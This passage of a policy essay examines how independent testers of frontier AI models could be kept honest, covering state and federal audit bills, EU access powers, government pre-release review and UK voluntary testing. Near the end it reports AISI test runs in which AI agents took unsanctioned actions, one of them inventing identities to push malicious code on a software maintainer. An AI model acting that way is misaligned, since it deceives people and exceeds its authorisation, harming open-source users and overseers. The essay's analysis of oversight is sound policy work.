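The audit is also narrow. It checks only whether the developer has followed the section of the law that requires it to write, publish and obey a safety plan. Since the developer writes the plan, an honest auditor could give a good report to a company that has followed a weak one. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, but a company does not break the law by having a plan that a better tester would have criticised.

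The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a similar annual audit and adds a second, tougher examination for developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to keep a licensed IVO at work continuously, with a report at least every six months. The IVO would assess whether the company's safeguards are adequate, not just whether the company has kept its own promises.

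Several details of the bill would make it harder to soften a report. The IVO must send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes to the official version before the government has seen it. The report must describe any serious limit on access. The department can also order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier finding, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

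The licensing rules reward candour more directly. An IVO must lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. In the earlier model, this raises C, the value of candour to the tester.

The developer still chooses and pays the IVO, and the bill's section on verification lets it switch to another later. Kalkar and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if one refused the top grade. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, wants a competitive market of verifiers, with the government revoking the licences of those whose work fails. Competition helps the public when customers want accuracy, but a developer may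 prefer speed and a favourable report, so whether this market serves the public depends on how often the government catches bad work.

Repeat assessments would be frequent enough if they made softening a report cost an IVO more than reporting in full. To use invented numbers, suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year from a developer, and a severe report raises its chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points. The severe report then has an expected cost of 0.20 × $20 million, or $4 million. Suppose also that the IVO's licence is worth $100 million, and softening the report raises its chance of losing the licence by two percentage points. Softening has an expected cost of $2 million, so an IVO that cared only about money would soften. If the department ordered enough repeat assessments to raise that added risk to five points, softening would cost $5 million and the IVO would do better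 to report in full.

The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, small testers might refuse the work, because one lawsuit could ruin them. But immunity removes much of the deterrent against careless or softened reports, and only a diligent licensing authority could replace that deterrent.

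A severe report would often have little effect on the developer. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether that response was adequate. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to it or publish the report, but none for leaving a weakness unfixed. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Fathom wants the government to have tools it could use earlier.

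If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois audits may never begin, because the federal law would replace the state's, according to a sponsor's office cited by Saxena. The largest developers would then face a better-designed examination, but an official appointed by the commerce secretary would supervise it.

### Powers and lists that may go unused

Article 92 is the strongest power in force as far as developers are concerned. The Commission can demand access to a model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can then require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

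The Commission may use this power only to judge whether a company complies with the Act, when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It does not appear to have announced any such evaluation by December 2026.

The Commission's power to demand source code may have an effect even if it is never used, because it gives companies a reason to take the Code of Practice seriously. The Code obliges signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.). But the company hires those evaluators and can claim either of two exemptions. If the Commission never sends evaluators of its own, it will not know whether the company's are any good. Nor will anyone know whether the Commission's staff could manage an evaluation, or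 how the Commission would respond if the American government objected to one.

California's SB 813 does not give anyone a right to test AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that have shown expertise, independence and documented methods, but Sen. McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary, and developers do not have to use an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive, and auditors must register by 2029.

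SB 813 could be a sensible first step toward compulsory audits, because a shortage of competent testers was one of the industry's better arguments against them. A list of approved IVOs would make it easier for the legislature to require audits later. Until then, a developer with something to hide can ignore the list, so the bill may improve the testers without changing which companies they test.

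Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer. Under a pilot law passed in May 2026, the state can approve up to five IVOs, and companies they verify can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases (Kalkar and colleagues). The incentive also makes a lenient IVO more attractive, because a favourable report could help the company in court.

### A government review with a deadline

Under the American AI Security Act, developers would have to show covered models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service, before release. MeriTalk reports that the agency would also receive information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, and that a substantial modification would require another review. The NSA would have 30 days to complete a review, with a possible extension of 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry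 out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without them if the government did not finish the review in time.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace such a review. He is probably right about the most dangerous weapons questions. The NSA's income also doesn't depend on developers' goodwill, and no developer can hire it away.

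The deadline reduces that strength somewhat, because a developer that takes five days to answer each of four requests uses up 20 of the first 30 days. Without a deadline, an understaffed agency or a hostile official could hold up a product indefinitely. The regulations could keep the deadline but stop the clock while the agency waits for an answer. Frances Kelsey relied on a similar rule when she kept sending back the thalidomide application as incomplete.

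Release by default also helps a government avoid responsibility. Officials who wanted to help a favoured company could let the deadline pass, and nobody would have to sign an approval. A requirement to publish the reason for every missed deadline would make this harder, though it would cause some embarrassment when the reason was a lack of staff.

The review would cover only abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and intelligence agencies rarely publish their findings. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which has no bill text yet, would combine government and outside testing. An aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that questions about biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while a third party might be better at testing whether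 agents deceive their operators. This division would prevent one department from controlling every finding, but someone would still have to decide who tests a model that raises both kinds of question.

In September, Senate leaders were negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. That question matters more when the government can block a release, because a softened finding could then let a dangerous model reach the market with the government's apparent approval.

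### What the remedies would cost

Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could do the most for their auditors' independence by no longer letting developers choose them. Kalkar and colleagues would leave that choice to a fund administrator, a separately governed body that also holds the money. Testers would bid by submitting a plan of what they would examine and what evidence they would need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would judge the testers' competence before comparing their prices. The developer could object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not pick a replacement.

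Such a body needs staff, rules and an appeals process, and developers would certainly try to influence it. The body might also send a team that knows less about the model than the one the developer would have hired. The shortage of testers makes this worse. If six groups are competent but four already work for the developer or a close rival, the administrator has only two to choose from.

British financial regulation uses a cheaper design. The Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent review of a firm by a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays. Illinois could let its attorney general appoint the auditor only when the one a developer chose seemed too close to the developer. Most audits would then cost no more than under the present law, though developers would still choose their own auditors most of the time.

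Under a pooled levy, developers would pay into a shared fund that pays testers, so no tester would be paid directly by the developer whose system it tests. American law already makes public companies pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget. A similar fund for AI could charge developers on a sliding scale and pay testers for completed stages of work, whatever they found. A levy alone would achieve little if developers still chose their testers, because the fund would then pay whichever tester the developer picked.

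The payers would also bargain over the fund, as drug companies do over the FDA's fees, unless the law set the levy by a formula. Voluntary funds are even less secure. Meta put $130 million over six years into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what users may post. The members' contracts are with the trust rather than Meta, which protects individual members. But Meta decides whether to provide the periodic top-ups the board needs.

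**A right to publish** means developers can keep less secret, and how much less depends on the permitted redactions. Charnock and colleagues recommend allowing redactions for sensitive information but not for unfavourable findings, much like the terms Apollo later obtained from OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act is weaker because the developer publishes the IVO's report and may redact whatever is reasonably necessary to protect, among other things, its "risk-prevention mechanisms". That could cover most of the useful content in a report on safeguards.

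The bill lets the Commerce Department, the attorney general or a participating state attorney general have a redaction reviewed within 30 days. An IVO that thought its main finding had been redacted from the public version could complain to one of them but could not start a review on its own. Giving it that right would take little more than some officials' time, and officials could still redact instructions for building a weapon.

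**Rotation** works mainly by fixing the tester's departure date. A tester that must leave after three years, however friendly its reports, gains less by pleasing the developer in the third year. But each change of tester loses knowledge of the developer's systems. If a new team needs three months to learn them, annual rotation wastes a quarter of its time, and rotation every three years wastes about a twelfth. The Illinois text sets no maximum or minimum term, so a developer could keep a friendly auditor for a decade or drop a severe one after a year. A single three-year contract that the developer could neither cancel nor renew would prevent both.

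Rotation does not address testers' career plans. **A cooling-off period**, which bars staff for a year or two from joining a developer they have examined, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Charnock and colleagues suggest such periods to stop evaluators from carrying one company's secrets to a rival. A ban written only for that purpose might leave evaluators free to join a company they had assessed.

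Testers already compete with developers for a small group of specialists, some of whom would refuse a testing job if it barred them from moving on to the best-paid work. Paying people while they wait would help, but if ten people left in one year and each received $300,000, the payments would take up a fifth of a $15 million budget like CAISI's. A ban limited to the companies a person had examined would be cheaper and fairer. For people who arrive from developers, Kalkar and colleagues favour a rule that bars anyone from helping to assess a company if they or a close relative hold shares in it.

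**A protected budget** matters most for government testers, which need protection from ministers more than from developers. A legislature could commit the money for five years, or fund the tester through a levy that ministers do not control. An incompetent tester would keep its money too, so the law would need some other check, such as public reviews of the tester's past findings. A later legislature could still take the money back.

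### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers and is funded largely by their fees. Such a body could pay salaries that governments cannot match and revise its tests as fast as the models change. It might also produce the common standards that AI testing lacks.

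Critics object that FINRA's members pay for their own policing. They often cite Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage firm belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while he ran one of the largest frauds in history. Madoff had also held senior positions in the industry's self-regulatory bodies. FINRA's defenders reply that he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business outside its jurisdiction, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency with wider powers, also missed it. The case shows that an industry body can fail badly, but not that a government tester would have done better.

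FINRA also has protections that an AI body would need a law to reproduce. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so they cannot escape a severe ruling by resigning. A government commission oversees FINRA and approves its rules. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk angering any one of them. An AI body might depend on only five members, and if they paid equal shares, an angry member could take away a fifth of its income by leaving.

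Hassabis's body would be a voluntary access deal with several developers at once unless membership were compulsory. If the law required membership and set a levy, the body could pay for testers that no single company controlled. The developers as a group would still have a strong interest in easy standards, so people from outside the industry would need to hold most of the seats in any part of the body that approves tests or appoints testers.

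### Voluntary deals backed by a threat of law

Britain's testing system is voluntary, but the government has left open the possibility of legislation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He noted that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In August he told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

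This policy keeps the advantages of informal cooperation and avoids locking in a weak statute. AISI can change its methods without waiting for Parliament, and the threat of a law gives it some protection if it writes a harsh report.

AISI did publish awkward results that summer. In 122 test runs in late July, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents, 17 of them by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent invented identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The report was awkward for AISI too, because it had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access. The report suggests that AISI wasn't afraid to name a developer, though it doesn't prove that the threat of legislation made AISI bolder.

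The threat has to be of something worse than the present deal. A developer will keep cooperating, even if it cares only about money, as long as

q × K > G

where q is the added chance of a new law if it restricts access, K is how much more that law would cost it than the voluntary deal, and G is what it gains from the restriction. Suppose a developer would gain $5 million by keeping AISI away from an embarrassing model, and that doing so would add five percentage points to the chance of a compulsory 30-day review. At the earlier invented cost of $300 million per launch, q × K is $15 million, and the developer lets AISI in. But if ministers threaten only a duty to give the access it already gives, K is close to zero. The developer can refuse until the law arrives and be hardly any worse off.

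Ministers would therefore do better to publish a draft bill that includes a review before release, and to say what would make them introduce it. The clause they proposed in October would allow inspections, which AISI cannot demand now, but the burden on a developer would depend heavily on how ministers used it. They could also have AISI publish a simple log for each model showing when it asked for access, when it got it, which version it received and for how long. The log would reveal unannounced restrictions as well as open refusals.

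Developers face less of a legal threat in the United States. According to MeriTalk, Trump's June order says that its voluntary framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. American officials have many informal ways to press a developer, but pressure of either kind protects testers only if the government wants their findings to come out. In 2026 officials used these informal means to control releases, while CAISI stopped publishing.

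Britain has also been slow to act on its threat to legislate. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but more than two years later Parliament had passed no such law. The loss of access to Mythos 5.1 first tested how ministers would respond. They did act, negotiating and proposing the October clause. But the company could cite the White House as a reason, and it had not released the model in Britain, so the episode did not show how ministers would treat a developer that simply refused.

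A fair test of the threat to legislate would be a developer releasing a frontier model in Britain after denying AISI the access it asked for, when no foreign government was to blame for the refusal. If ministers have not introduced a bill within about six months, other developers can reasonably conclude that refusing is safe. The threat could fail sooner if the government came to rely so heavily on a company's models for its own cyber defence that it could not risk losing them. Once the threat had failed, AISI would depend solely on developers' goodwill, and even a mediocre law making testing compulsory would be worth its drawbacks.
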